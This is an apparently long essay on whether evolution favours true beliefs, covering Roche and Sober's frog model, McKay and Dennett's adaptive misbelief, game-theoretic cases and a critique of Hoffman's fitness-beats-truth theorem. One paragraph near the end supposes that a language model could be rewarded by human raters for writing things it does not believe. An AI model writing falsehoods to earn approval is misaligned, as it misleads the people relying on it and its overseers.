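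The frogs live among flies and BBs, small pellets for air guns. At any moment there is a fly with probability *s*₁, a pellet with probability *s*₂, or neither. Eating a fly brings a benefit of *b*₁, and eating a pellet does harm of *c*. The SAFE frog can believe only that there is a fly or a pellet, or that there is neither. It is always right, but it can't treat flies and pellets differently, so it eats both. The RISKY frog can believe that there is a fly, a pellet, or neither, and it eats only when it believes there is a fly. It mistakes a fly for a pellet with probability *e*₁ and a pellet for a fly with probability *e*₂.

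Both frogs behave identically when there is neither a fly nor a pellet, so we can ignore those occasions. When there is a fly, SAFE always eats it, but RISKY misses it with probability *e*₁. This costs RISKY an average of *b*₁*s*₁*e*₁. When there is a pellet, SAFE always eats it, but RISKY avoids it with probability 1 − *e*₂, which saves an average of *cs*₂(1 − *e*₂). RISKY therefore does better than SAFE exactly when

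*c* · *s*₂ · (1 − *e*₂) > *b*₁ · *s*₁ · *e*₁

In Roche and Sober's example, *s*₁ = 1/8, *s*₂ = 5/8, *c* = 80 and *b*₁ = 2, so the condition becomes 50(1 − *e*₂) > 0.25*e*₁. If RISKY mistakes flies for pellets at the same rate as it mistakes pellets for flies, it does better than a frog that is never wrong as long as that rate is below 200/201, or about 99.5 per cent.

The reason is that SAFE does terribly. In 800 encounters, a frog will meet 100 flies and 500 pellets. The table compares SAFE with two RISKY frogs and with a frog that has the same beliefs as SAFE but never eats flies or pellets.

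| Frog | Flies eaten | Pellets eaten | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 100 | 500 | −39,800 |
| RISKY, wrong 90% of the time | 10 | 450 | −35,980 |
| RISKY, wrong 10% of the time | 90 | 50 | −3,820 |
| SAFE, but never eats | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The frog that never eats does best, provided that it can find something else to live on, and it is never wrong. RISKY can beat it only if *b*₁*s*₁(1 − *e*₁) > *cs*₂*e*₂, which with these numbers requires error rates below 1/201, or about 0.5 per cent. Roche and Sober mention that their condition would be different if SAFE never ate, but say that the lesson would be the same. It would be the same in that RISKY could still win, but the highest error rate at which it could do so would fall from 99.5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The example therefore gives little reason to expect animals to be wrong nearly all the time.

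A less extreme example supports their main point better. Suppose there are 100 flies and 100 pellets, eating a fly gains a frog 2, eating a pellet loses it 2, and RISKY is wrong 10 per cent of the time. A SAFE frog ends up with nothing, whether it eats everything or refuses everything. RISKY gains 180 from the flies and loses 20 from the pellets, so it clearly does better than SAFE, even though it has some false beliefs and SAFE has none.

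RISKY makes mistakes because it tries to answer a harder question than SAFE does. SAFE's best credence that there is a fly is 0.5, which gives it a Brier score of 0.25. RISKY's average score is lower, and therefore better, at 0.1, even if it is certain every time. RISKY is thus more accurate on the question that affects what a frog should do. The example shows that selection need not favour the animal with the fewest false beliefs, but not that it favours an animal that is inaccurate about flies.

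Roche and Sober think the conditions that favour their RISKY frog are common. In their view, many animals can tell nutritious things from harmful ones, and live where the harmful things are more common and do more harm than the nutritious ones do good. They don't claim that any actual animal is like the frog, and they conclude only that animals with beliefs probably have some false ones. Few of the philosophers who expect mostly true beliefs would deny this.

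### What a false alarm means

We can count an alarm as a false belief only if we know what it means. Mouse A's alarm might mean that a cat is approaching, in which case it is usually false. But it might mean only that something is approaching, and then it is always true.

Roche and Sober suggest choosing between such interpretations by treating each one as a hypothesis about what causes the animal's internal state, and comparing the hypotheses using the Akaike Information Criterion. This statistical score estimates how well a model will predict new data. It goes up when the model fits the existing data better, and down by one for each adjustable parameter. Suppose a frog's state nearly always occurs when there is a fly, and only occasionally when there is just a pellet. The hypothesis that flies cause the state and the hypothesis that flies or pellets cause it each have one adjustable parameter,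 so the one that fits better gets the higher score. The hypothesis about flies fits better here, so the frog's occasional reactions to pellets count as mistakes.

By this test, mouse A has a true belief each time it runs, which is not how Nanay describes it. It runs from shadows just as readily as from cats, so the hypothesis that anything approaching causes its alarm fits perfectly, and the one that only cats do fits badly. Roche and Sober admit that a state's cause may not be the whole of its meaning, and they only hope that their results will carry over to better theories. Still, Stich's argument is more secure if the animal is somewhat selective. A mouse that ran from nine cats in ten and one harmless thing in ten would raise 36 true alarms and 96 false ones in the environment described earlier. Its alarm would be much more closely connected with cats than with anything else, yet nearly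 three-quarters of its alarms would be false.

### Caution in the action instead of the belief

The main reply to Stich is that an animal can be cautious without believing anything false. If a mouse loses 1 unit of payoff by running away and 100 units by being caught, it should run whenever its credence that there is a predator is above 0.01. That value is its decision threshold, the credence above which running has a higher expected payoff than staying.

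Suppose predators cause 5 per cent of the rustles in the grass. A mouse with an accurate credence of 0.05 expects to lose 5 if it stays and 1 if it runs, so it should run. Another mouse might believe there is a predator whenever it hears a rustle. It would run just as often, but its belief would be wrong 95 per cent of the time. Its average Brier score would be 0.95, compared with 0.0475 for the first mouse.

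People often act like the mouse with the accurate credence. Someone who buys fire insurance doesn't have to believe that her house will burn down. In Stephens's example, a person who thinks there is a small chance of a tiger has an excellent reason to leave, and she doesn't need to believe that the tiger is there.

This reply shows that an animal can avoid costly errors without having false beliefs. It doesn't show that selection favours true beliefs, because both mice run from every rustle and so are equally likely to survive.

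A mouse with accurate beliefs and a mouse that is always sure there is a predator act differently when running away loses them more in some places than in others. Suppose that half of the rustles occur while the mouse is eating from a rich pile of seeds, where it would lose 10 by running. The decision threshold there is 0.1, so a mouse with a credence of 0.05 should stay, with an expected loss of 5. A mouse that is sure there is a predator will run and lose 10. Over both places, the accurate mouse loses an average of 3 per rustle and the other loses 5.5.

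One could correct the second mouse's behaviour by making it harder to alarm while it is eating. The same evidence would then make it believe there is a predator when it is at the edge of the field but not when it is beside the seeds. It would behave correctly in both places, but it would have trouble combining separate pieces of evidence. Suppose it hears a rustle beside the seeds and then notices a faint smell that is four times as likely if there is a predator. The accurate mouse can raise its credence from 0.05 to about 0.17 and leave, because 0.17 is above the threshold of 0.1. A mouse that has only decided that there is no predator has no record of how close it came to deciding the opposite.

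The reply works only for beliefs that help an animal by informing its choices, so it doesn't apply to the positive illusions that McKay and Dennett think are useful in themselves.

### What the separation requires

An animal can be cautious in its actions rather than its beliefs only if it represents how likely a danger is separately from how bad it would be. The frogs in Roche and Sober's model don't do this. Roche and Sober assume that the frogs have no desires distinct from their beliefs, and that a belief, or something like one, is enough to make a frog act. Such a frog can't believe that there is probably a pellet and decide to risk eating it anyway. If its "fly" state always makes it eat, the only way to make it more careful about eating is to make it slower to enter that state.

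Roche and Sober say that separating beliefs from desires introduces complications, and refer readers to Stephens, who claims that there is "no monolithic answer" to whether true beliefs are an evolutionary advantage. The mouse example illustrates one reason to expect this even for animals with separate beliefs and desires. If a danger is equally bad every time, and so is running away, a fixed tendency to exaggerate does no harm. Once either varies, or the mouse has to use the same belief for several decisions, exaggeration leads it to make choices it could have avoided.

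The animal must also have the resources for both kinds of representation. The philosopher James Sage, whom Sullivan-Bissett quotes, notes that reliable thinking takes time, storage space and energy, which an animal might do better to use for something else. Stich similarly says that a way of forming beliefs that uses fewer resources may be good enough even if it is less reliable. A mouse that pauses to compare a credence with a threshold may also react too late.

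Sullivan-Bissett replies that selection didn't have to make all our beliefs reliable. On her view, true beliefs need only have given our ancestors an advantage at certain key moments, perhaps only when the beliefs were about things like food, warmth and sex. That may be enough to give our beliefs the function of being true, but we can't infer from this how often they will be true, as Millikan's example of sperm shows.

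An animal also may not need beliefs and desires to respond to varying costs. *The adaptive importance of cognitive efficiency* argues that animals driven by reflexes can be just as flexible, and that beliefs and desires evolved because they make thinking more efficient. For example, suppose an animal can detect 20 signs of danger in 10 kinds of situation. It could have a separate reflex for each of the 200 combinations, or it could store a credence for each sign and a decision threshold for each situation, which takes 30 numbers and some means of comparing them. With only two signs and two situations, it would need either four reflexes or four numbers and the means of comparing them, so it may be better off with no beliefs about danger.

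Even people let the consequences of a mistake affect what they believe as well as what they do. Sullivan-Bissett observes that she needs very little evidence to believe that *The Simpsons* will be on television tonight, but much more to believe that the bank is open on Saturday if she has an important cheque to deal with before Monday. The higher stakes make her check more carefully before forming a belief, which should make her belief about the bank more accurate. Stich's cautious animal also responds to the stakes, but by leaning towards whichever belief is safer. High stakes can therefore encourage accuracy or bias, depending partly on whether there is time to check.

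### Beliefs about what to eat and representations of where it is

One objection to Stich is that an animal needs to be right only about what matters. Stich agrees, but he asks how we should specify which truths matter. If they are the ones that help an animal survive and reproduce, then we have said only that selection favours beliefs that help animals survive and reproduce.

Nanay thinks he can answer this without circular reasoning. He imagines an animal that can digest only apples and tries to find them by looking for red, round things. Whether this works depends on the environment. The animal will go hungry if most apples are green, and poison itself if there are red, round mushrooms. But once it has decided to eat something, it has to represent where the thing is, how wide to open its hand and how hard to lift. Nanay calls these "pragmatic representations", and he argues that a reliable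 mechanism for producing them is an advantage in every environment, because without one the animal couldn't do anything successfully.

A pragmatic representation can be correct and still do harm. If the animal reaches for a poisonous mushroom, correctly representing the mushroom's position will help the animal poison itself. Nanay also imagines that someone throws a hand grenade at him and he catches it, which he can do only because he represents its position and size correctly. But he would need an equally correct representation to duck. The mistake was deciding to catch the grenade, and a worse sense of where things are would not have been a good remedy. Similarly, in a place where almost everything is poisonous, an animal that can pick things up at least has a chance of eating something safe.

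He also argues that pragmatic representations avoid the trade-off between the two kinds of reliability. An animal that eats red things has to notice when something is red, but it does not matter if it confuses blue with black. With position, however, the animal has to notice when something is on its left, on its right, above it or anywhere else. If it often represented things as being on its left when they were somewhere else, it would often fail to notice where they really were, and so would not be good at noticing every position. High world-to-head reliability for every position therefore implies high head-to-world reliability.

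This argument works for the animal's representations of position taken together, but not always for each one. Suppose that 98 per cent of apples are straight ahead, 1 per cent are on the left and 1 per cent are on the right. The animal gets 95 per cent of the apples in each position right, and divides its mistakes equally between the other two positions. Out of 10,000 apples, it will represent about 340 as being on the left, but only 95 of those will be there. Its head-to-world reliability for "left" is therefore about 28 per cent, even though it is right 95 per cent of the time overall. An animal that always reached straight ahead would do better, since it would be right 98 per cent of the time. Nanay's argument depends on there being an advantage in noticing every position, and in this environment there may be none. The assumption is more plausible for real animals, since the position of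 an apple relative to an animal's hand changes whenever the animal moves.

The risk of a serious error can also affect the representations that guide movement. A squirrel that jumps too short may fall to its death, whereas one that jumps slightly too far gets a few scratches. Since it can't judge gaps perfectly, it should aim a little beyond the far branch. It could do this by judging the gap as well as it can and then adding a margin, or by overestimating the gap and jumping the distance it estimates. The reply to Stich was that animals can put the caution into the action, but this is harder when a representation directly controls the action, because there may be no later step at which to add the margin.

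Either way, the squirrel's estimate has to get longer when the gap does. Stich's cautious animal doesn't need its belief that there is danger to follow the facts that closely. Nanay is right that selection strongly favors pragmatic representations that follow the facts closely, even if it allows a constant error in one direction. But he thinks these representations are probably unconscious and very different from beliefs. His argument gives no similar reason to expect accuracy when the animal has to judge whether the red thing in front of it is an apple.

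## The view that some false beliefs pay in themselves

Stich's cautious animal has false alarms because it can't notice every predator without them. McKay and Dennett compare this kind of bias to that of a smoke detector. People prefer a detector that goes off too often to one that misses fires, but would rather have one that did neither. McKay and Dennett ask whether there are also false beliefs that an animal would be worse off without, even if it could always tell what was true without effort.

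Many false beliefs come from a breakdown in the system that forms beliefs. In one rare delusion, people mistake their own reflection for a stranger who follows them around. Breen, Caine and Coltheart studied two patients with this delusion. One was bad at recognising faces, and the other recognised faces but didn't understand mirrors. Other people have these problems without the delusion, so the researchers proposed that each patient also had a second fault, which let him accept a very implausible explanation of what he saw.

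Other false beliefs come from a mind that is working normally. A straight stick looks bent in water because our visual system doesn't correct for refraction, and a sensible person can believe a skilful liar. A pocket calculator has a similar limitation if it divides 10 by 3, multiplies the result by 3 and displays 9.999999. Its designers knew about such errors and accepted them.

McKay and Dennett are looking for a rarer case, a false belief that itself regularly helps the believer survive or reproduce. They find no good parallel among manufactured objects. Some car mirrors make other cars look further away than they are, but the driver benefits from the wide view, not from misjudging the distance. So they imagine an alarm clock that sets itself ten minutes ahead during the night to give its owner more time to get ready. The false time would stop helping once the owner found out and allowed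 for it.

Brains can make similar corrections. People who put on glasses that distort or invert what they see make serious mistakes at first, but act almost normally after a few days. A false signal can keep misleading an animal only if whatever receives the signal doesn't learn to correct for it.

On McKay and Dennett's account, selection favours a tendency to hold a certain belief whatever the evidence, and the belief is false whenever the facts happen not to match it. They don't claim that any belief is useful *because* it is false. A father who thinks his daughter is cleverer than most children may take better care of her, but he would do the same if she really were cleverer, so the process rewards neither accuracy nor error.

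"The Evolution of Misbelief" also considers whether some delusions protect people. A boat's engine may have a shear pin, a cheap part that snaps when the propeller hits a log and so saves more expensive parts. Perhaps extreme stress can similarly disable the checks that normally keep people from believing whatever comforts them. One musician, who lost the use of his arms and legs in a car accident, became convinced that his former partner was still faithful to him, although the partner had cut off all contact and started another relationship. Butler, who described the case, thought the delusion protected him from despair. But the musician also had severe head injuries, which might have caused the delusion without its serving any protective purpose. Even if a delusion makes someone less unhappy, it doesn't necessarily help him have more descendants.

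### Positive illusions

McKay and Dennett accept only "positive illusions" as candidates for false beliefs that are beneficial in themselves. These are unrealistically favourable beliefs about oneself, one's future or one's family. They cite Gagné and Lydon's finding that 95 per cent of people rate their partners above the average partner for intelligence, attractiveness, warmth and sense of humour. In a study by Wenger and Fowers, 86 per cent of parents thought that their children had more good qualities than the average child, and parents with such views tended to be more satisfied with parenthood.

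If only half of all partners can be better than average, at least 45 out of every 100 people in the first study were wrong. Cokely and Feltz objected, in a commentary on the original article, that sometimes most people are better than average. For example, if nine drivers have one accident each and a tenth has eleven, the average is two, and nine of the ten have a better record than that. McKay and Dennett reply in *Our Evolving Beliefs About Evolved Misbelief* that people also overrate themselves on normally distributed traits, where only half can be above average.

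Even if positive illusions are common, they might not be useful. Some of the evidence that they are useful comes from a study that Reed and colleagues began in the late 1980s of gay men who had been diagnosed with AIDS about a year earlier. The researchers measured how far each man realistically accepted his death, partly by whether he rejected the statement "I refuse to believe that this problem has happened". Two-thirds of the men had died by the end of the study, and those who scored high on acceptance typically died nine months earlier than those who scored low. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for age, time since diagnosis, number of symptoms and how healthy the men said they were.

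Taylor and colleagues suggest that positive illusions reduce the body's response to stress. That response is useful in an emergency but harmful if it continues for long. They found that healthy adults who had flattering views of themselves had weaker cardiovascular responses to stress, recovered faster and had lower resting levels of cortisol, a stress hormone.

These findings are correlations, so they don't show that the beliefs improved anyone's health. Some of the men with AIDS may have accepted death because they could tell they were getting worse in ways the researchers didn't measure. A person can also refuse to dwell on an illness without having a false belief about it.

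False hope can also help someone who takes a dummy pill, but McKay and Dennett don't count this as an adaptive misbelief. They follow Humphrey, who suggests that the body holds back its immune defences, which use a lot of its resources, until there are signs of safety, such as medical care. In the past such signs were usually genuine, so a response to them could evolve. The body now mistakes the dummy pill for such a sign and responds in the same way.

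Several commentators also pointed out that positive illusions show up more reliably in Western societies, and Kruger and colleagues cited many cases in which people underrate themselves. McKay and Dennett answer that cultures, like genes, evolve, and that errors in different directions may be useful in different areas of life. Both answers are reasonable, but together they make the theory compatible with almost any pattern of errors, unless someone predicts beforehand which errors people will make in which areas.

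There are also simpler explanations. Dunning suggested that people often don't get the information that would correct them, and Marcus suggested that they have a general tendency to notice evidence that confirms what they already think. McKay and Dennett grant that more research is needed on whether people have these illusions where they would be useful, and whether the errors go in the expected direction.

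Frankish doubted that positive illusions are beliefs, since people may just adopt a flattering view of themselves as a policy. Flanagan said that nothing is wrong with a player believing she *can* win. McKay and Dennett replied that two opponents often both believe they *will* win, in which case one of them has a false belief.

Such a belief could help in a way that a policy couldn't. Suppose an athlete's chance of winning a race is 0.3 plus a quarter of her credence that she will win. A credence of 0.4 is accurate, because it gives her a chance of 0.4. Raising her credence to 0.8 raises her chance to 0.5. If the prize is worth 10, the extra confidence gains her an average of 1 in any race she would have entered anyway. But it also makes her willing to pay 6 to enter, because she expects to win 8 on average. She will actually win an average of 5, and so lose 1. If she often has to decide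 which races are worth entering, she may do better with less confidence.

### How a mistake can win a game of chicken

A false belief can also be useful because of how others react to it. The game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other, is a simple way to see how creatures like those in Smead's work (2009) could gain by misperceiving their payoffs. These are the payoffs for one driver:

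| | The other goes straight | The other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| She goes straight | 0 | 4 |
| She swerves | 1 | 3 |

Animals that compete for food can face a similar choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* describes the Hawk–Dove game, in which a Hawk takes all the food from a Dove, two Doves share it, and two Hawks fight over it and risk injury. The game has the same structure as chicken if an injury does more harm than the food does good.

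Suppose both drivers know the real payoffs and each goes straight half the time. Going straight then brings an average of 2, and so does swerving, so neither driver can gain by changing. Now suppose one driver mistakenly thinks a crash is worth 2. Going straight will seem better to her whatever the other driver does, because 2 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 3. If he knows she believes this, he should swerve, and she will get 4 while he gets 1. But if both drivers make this mistake, they will crash and each get 0.

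She gains only because her opponent can tell what she believes. If her opponents couldn't tell, they would keep mixing equally, and she would average 2 like everyone else.

If a proportion *x* of drivers make the mistake and everyone can recognise them, they average 4(1 − *x*), while accurate drivers average 2(1 − *x*) + *x*. The mistaken drivers do better, and so the mistake spreads, until they make up two-thirds of the population. At that point everyone averages 1.33, which is less than the 2 they would get if they were all accurate. Selection can therefore spread a false belief even when that belief makes the whole population worse off.

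Heifetz and Spiegel (1999), in *The Evolution of Biased Perceptions*, prove more generally that in a large class of two-person interactions, individuals with biased perceptions take over the population. This is so even if others don't always recognise them, and even if they sometimes play "against nature", where there is no opponent to react. For example, the mistaken driver might sometimes meet a fallen tree. She would crash and get 0, whereas an accurate driver would swerve and get 1. If mistaken drivers are rare and other drivers always recognise them, they still do better on average than accurate drivers as long as fewer than two-thirds of the obstacles are trees. If other drivers recognise them only half the time, fewer than half of the obstacles must be trees.

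Small mistakes can help too, because they do little direct harm but may still affect what others do. Imagine two firms that make the same product at no cost and sell it at a price of 12 minus their total output. If both know this, each will produce 4 and earn 16. A firm that thinks the 12 is 13 will produce too much. If its rival doesn't react, it will produce 4.5 and earn 15.75, so the mistake costs it only 0.25. But if the rival knows about the mistake, it will cut its own output to about 3.7, and the mistaken firm will earn about 17.1. If more profitable firms kept replacing less profitable ones, the mistake would grow until every firm thought the 12 was 14.4. Each would then earn only 11.5, but a firm that knew the truth would earn about 10.2.

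But the firm could discover its mistake. If it thinks the 12 is a 13, it will expect a price of about 4.7 and get only 3.7. The mistaken driver will get no such evidence if everyone swerves for her, because she will never find out what a crash is like. A useful false belief is likely to last longer when others' reactions to it prevent the believer from testing it.

The driver might not have a false belief at all. Someone who knew exactly what a crash would do to her, but didn't much mind, would drive the same way and also get 4. To tell the two apart, we would need to know something else, such as what each would expect to happen to two other drivers in a crash.

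Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz (2014), in *Evolving useful delusions*, describe simulated agents that evolve false perceptions of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each agent played on a network where it had three neighbours. The agents did what seemed best for themselves, but they misperceived the game and so cooperated, which raised the population's welfare. Like the frogs in Roche and Sober's model, they couldn't change their behaviour without changing how they represented the world. Agents that saw the payoffs correctly but also cared about their neighbours could have cooperated just as well.

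### Self-deception and beliefs that others reward

Robert Trivers thinks self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. If animals often deceive each other, selection will favour those that can spot a deceiver. It may then also favour deceivers who don't know they are lying, since they won't give themselves away. A driver who only pretends not to fear a crash may look frightened, but one who really thinks crashes are harmless won't.

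An obvious problem with Trivers's theory is that someone who believes his own lie about where the food is can't go and eat it. McKay and Dennett also knew of no direct evidence for the theory, and some preliminary evidence counts against it. McKay, Novello and Taylor had strangers meet briefly and then play a single anonymous prisoner's dilemma with each of the others. When players could double the stakes in one game, they were less likely to choose a partner who had scored high on a self-deception test. This suggests that self-deceivers seemed less trustworthy, though the test measured a general tendency to self-deception, not whether anyone believed a particular lie.

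People can also reward each other for holding certain beliefs, and the philosopher Daniel Williams calls such beliefs socially adaptive. If the members of a group trust only those who share their creed, a sincere believer can win their trust without pretending. Bulbulia and Sosis suggest that a shared religious myth may help people cooperate by giving them similar attitudes and responses. McKay and Dennett add that the myth might stop helping if people understood too well how it does so. Socially adaptive beliefs also work better if nobody can show that they are false, and Sperber notes that many religious beliefs are too obscure to have a definite meaning that anyone could check.

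Johnson and Bering argue that belief in watchful gods is useful because it stops people from doing selfish things for which others might punish them. In one experiment, Bering, McLeod and Shackelford casually told some students that the ghost of a dead graduate student had recently been seen in the testing room. These students were less willing than others to cheat on a computer task. But the experimenters didn't record who believed in ghosts, so the story may have made students uneasy without convincing them of anything. McKay and Dennett point out that selection could also have made people careful by giving them accurate beliefs and a cautious policy.

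### When an accurate belief would do as well

In the game of chicken, a driver with accurate beliefs could do as well as a mistaken one if she could lock her steering wheel where the other driver could see it. He would swerve, and she would get a payoff of 4. She would also have an advantage over the mistaken driver, because she could leave the wheel unlocked when she saw a tree or a driver who had already locked his own wheel.

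A false belief can do better than an accurate belief combined with a suitable policy only if it does something besides guide the believer's choices. It might affect her body directly, as hope may do by reducing stress. Other people might also react to it, but this gives the false belief an advantage only if they can tell what she believes and it would be difficult or harmful for her to get the same reaction by pretending or by committing herself in advance. If she can pretend without difficulty or harm to herself, she can tell people what they want to hear and use her accurate beliefs to make decisions.

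McKay and Dennett say that evolution will reliably give an organism false beliefs only if the organism can't adjust its policies to suit the truth, or if giving it false beliefs takes fewer resources or is more robust. They think we can't tell how often this happens until we know more about how real minds work and what resources their mechanisms need. Haselton and Buss make a related point against the reply to Stich, arguing that selection didn't necessarily solve a problem without false beliefs just because it could have.

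There is also a limit to how many useful beliefs can be false. McKay and Dennett imagine that people start saying "You're the most wonderful person I've met!" to everyone. It might cheer people up at first, but soon it would just mean "hello". Similarly, if an internal state was always wrong, we could read it as meaning something else, as with the robot and the locked door. The mistaken driver can benefit from her false belief about crashes only because she has many true beliefs about cars and roads.

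A trained system could meet some of these conditions. It has no stress hormones, but an AI agent that overestimated its chance of solving a problem might work on it for longer, and training could reinforce the overestimate if this led to more solutions. Training could also make the agent persistent without giving it a false belief. People who rate a language model's answers respond to what it writes, so the model can be rewarded for writing something false without believing it, unless it has difficulty representing one thing and writing another. But if engineers rewarded a system for what they found in its internal states, or trained it against opponents that could inspect those states, a false belief could be useful even if the system could easily write things it didn't believe.

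## The view that perception tracks payoffs and not the world

McKay and Dennett look for unusual cases in which a false belief helps the believer. Donald Hoffman thinks something similar holds for perception as a whole, because natural selection shapes it to guide behaviour rather than to show us what the world is like. He calls this the interface theory of perception, after the desktop on a computer screen. A file's icon may be blue and square and in the top corner of the screen, and you can click on it to open or delete the file, but the file itself isn't blue or square, or in the top corner of the computer. Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) explain that the desktop is useful because it hides how the computer works. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, in *The interface theory of perception*, treat space and time as the desktop and physical objects as its icons.

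In an essay for Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), Hoffman says we should take our perceptions seriously but not literally. In his view, we should keep away from cliffs and snakes, but only because our perceptions of them are a good guide to how to act.

Hoffman's argument begins with the difference between what something is and how much it benefits an organism. Hoffman and Singh (2012) point out that fitness depends on the organism, its state and its activity, as well as on the world. A dead antelope is worth a lot to a hungry lion, less to a full one and nothing to a rabbit. More of a resource isn't always better either, since an animal that needs water to survive can also drown in it. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash claim that accurate perception survives only if fitness varies "monotonically" with the truth, meaning that the payoff always rises, or always falls,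 as the quantity increases.

Hoffman and his colleagues call perception accurate if it preserves structure. An animal that sees small amounts of something as red and large amounts as green preserves the order of the amounts, but one that sees middling amounts as green and both extremes as red does not. This is an unusual standard. A commenter on Leiter Reports (2019) recalls Christopher Peacocke's example of an animal that sees a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away, and is safer as a result. Most people would call that a mistake, but it passes Hoffman's test as long as more distant predators always look more distant.

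### A frog with two signals

In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) imagine a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. Suppose that a pool's salt level is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and that the eggs hatch at levels 4 to 7. The frog has to choose between two pools, and its eyes can send its brain only two signals.

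One frog splits the levels by amount, with one signal for 1–5 and the other for 6–10. Each signal covers five levels, two of which are good, so its eggs hatch 40 per cent of the time whichever pool it picks. Another frog splits the levels by payoff, with one signal for 4–7 and the other for everything else. It fails only if both pools are bad, with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so its eggs hatch 64 per cent of the time. Selection will favour the second frog, although it can't tell nearly fresh water from very salty water.

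Suppose both frogs also eat an insect that lives only in pools with a salt level above 5. The first frog finds food 75 per cent of the time. The second does no better than chance, because half the salt levels that produce each of its signals are above 5.

| Signals | Eggs hatch (4–7) | Finds food (above 5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 and 6–10 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.575 |
| 4–7 and the rest | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
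| 1–3 and 4–10 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.585 |
| One for each level | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.695 |

If both goals matter equally, splitting by amount is now very slightly better. The best frogs with two signals split the levels into either 1–3 and 4–10 or 1–7 and 8–10, and both splits preserve order. A frog with ten signals does as well as possible at both tasks if it knows which task it is doing and what each signal means for that task.

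Mark, Marion and Hoffman's simulated animals had only one goal. *Evolutionary Dynamics and Accurate Perception* (Angelucci, Fano and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which animals choose among three territories, each with between 1 and 100 units of a resource. The payoff is highest at 50 units. Some animals perceive the exact amount, but the extra information reduces their payoff. Others see only three colours, which they assign either by amount or by payoff. When the reduction for information is reasonable, the animals that assign colours by payoff take over the population from most starting mixes of the three types.

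### The fitness-beats-truth theorem

Simulations show only what happens with the payoffs somebody chose. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues try to prove a general result. They compare two strategies for choosing among several items when an animal perceives each item only through a signal. Animals using either strategy have the same senses and know how probable each state of the world is, which signals it produces and what payoff it brings.

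- "Truth" works out which state of the world is most probable given each signal. It then chooses the signal whose most probable state has the highest payoff.
- "Fitness-only" works out the average payoff for each signal, weighting every possible state by its probability. It then chooses the signal with the highest average.

In their example, an animal chooses between two items of food that give it different signals. There are three kinds of food:

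| Food | How common | Chance of signal 1 | Chance of signal 2 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| B | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| C | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

Signal 1 most probably comes from B, and signal 2 from C. Truth compares B's payoff of 4 with C's payoff of 3 and chooses signal 1. But the chance of getting the excellent food A is 1 in 5 with signal 2 and 1 in 13 with signal 1. The average payoff is 6.6 for signal 2 and 5 for signal 1, so Truth makes the worse choice every time.

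The theorem concerns how often this sort of thing happens. Prakash and colleagues state that, over all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least

(*n* − 3) / (*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of signals. "Strictly dominates" means that Fitness-only does at least as well as Truth against either kind of opponent and better against at least one, so that it will eventually take over a very large population. The bound is 0 for three signals, one-half for five and 0.98 for 101.

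The first step of the proof is sound. Fitness-only chooses the signal with the highest average payoff, so Truth can't choose one with a higher average. Truth can equal that average only if both strategies prefer the same signal. Prakash and colleagues estimate how often that happens. They say there are *n* ways for the strategies to agree, out of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ways of pairing signals, which makes the probability of agreement 2/(*n* − 1).

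This second step is much weaker. *n*(*n* − 1)/2 is the number of ways to pick two *different* signals, so it leaves out every case of agreement. With two signals, the formula gives an impossible probability of 2. It also treats the two choices as unrelated, although both depend on the same probabilities and payoffs. The frog with ten signals is a counterexample. By the formula, Truth and Fitness-only should differ at least seven times in nine. But each of the frog's signals can come from only one salt level, so the most probable level is always the real one, and Truth and Fitness-only always make the same choice.

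It would matter if Truth usually lost, even without a reliable number, but Truth is a strange name for a strategy that ignores everything except the most probable state. After signal 2, the probability that the food is A is 0.2, and Truth acts as if it were 0. Its expected Brier score for the claim that the food is A is therefore 0.20. An animal with the accurate credence of 0.2 would have a better score, 0.16, and if it combined its credences with the payoffs, it would choose signal 2, just as Fitness-only does. Such an animal would do better than Truth in this example and have a more accurate picture of the world. In the same way, the mouse runs from a rustle because there is a small chance of a predator, without believing that one is there.

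A Fitness-only animal needn't have any such picture. It could inherit a preference for signal 2, with no idea that the world contains three kinds of food. We can't infer from the theorem which kind of animal to expect, because both make the same choices. If the payoffs changed, an animal with accurate credences could put the new payoffs into the same calculation, whereas the other would need a new preference.

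### Changing environments

Angelucci and colleagues think Hoffman's argument fails when environments change. In their example, sparrows tend to catch the bigger worms, so the worms evolve to be smaller. A sparrow that judges a place by the payoff it used to bring will stay where there is no longer enough to eat, but one that perceives the worms can look for a place with more or bigger worms.

They build two models. In the first, two quantities *x* and *y* rise and fall over time, and the benefit to the animal is *x* + *y* − *xy*/*I*, where *I* is a constant. A partly realist animal perceives both quantities and adds them up, which is nearly right. An interface animal starts with an exact estimate of the benefit but never updates it. Suppose both quantities start at 10 and *I* is 100. The benefit is 19, which the interface animal estimates correctly, while the realist estimates 20. If *x*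 then falls to 5 and *y* to 2, the benefit falls to 6.9. The realist now estimates 7, and the interface animal still estimates 19.

Angelucci and colleagues conclude that the realist is closer to the real benefit at all later times. This can't be true right after the start, when the interface animal's estimate is still almost perfect, but the realist will be closer most of the time if *I* is large. A bigger problem is that the interface animal never looks at its environment again. The frog that splits salt levels by payoff looks at each pool, so the model isn't a fair test of what Hoffman has in mind.

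In the second model, populations differ in how much they know. There are *N* facts that could matter, and a population that gathers *K* of them pays a cost of *cK*/(*N* − *K*), which rises steeply as it approaches knowing everything. In each generation *f* harmful changes occur, and each does an average harm of *w* to a population that doesn't know about it. The best amount of knowledge is

*K* = *N*(1 − √(*c*/*fw*)).

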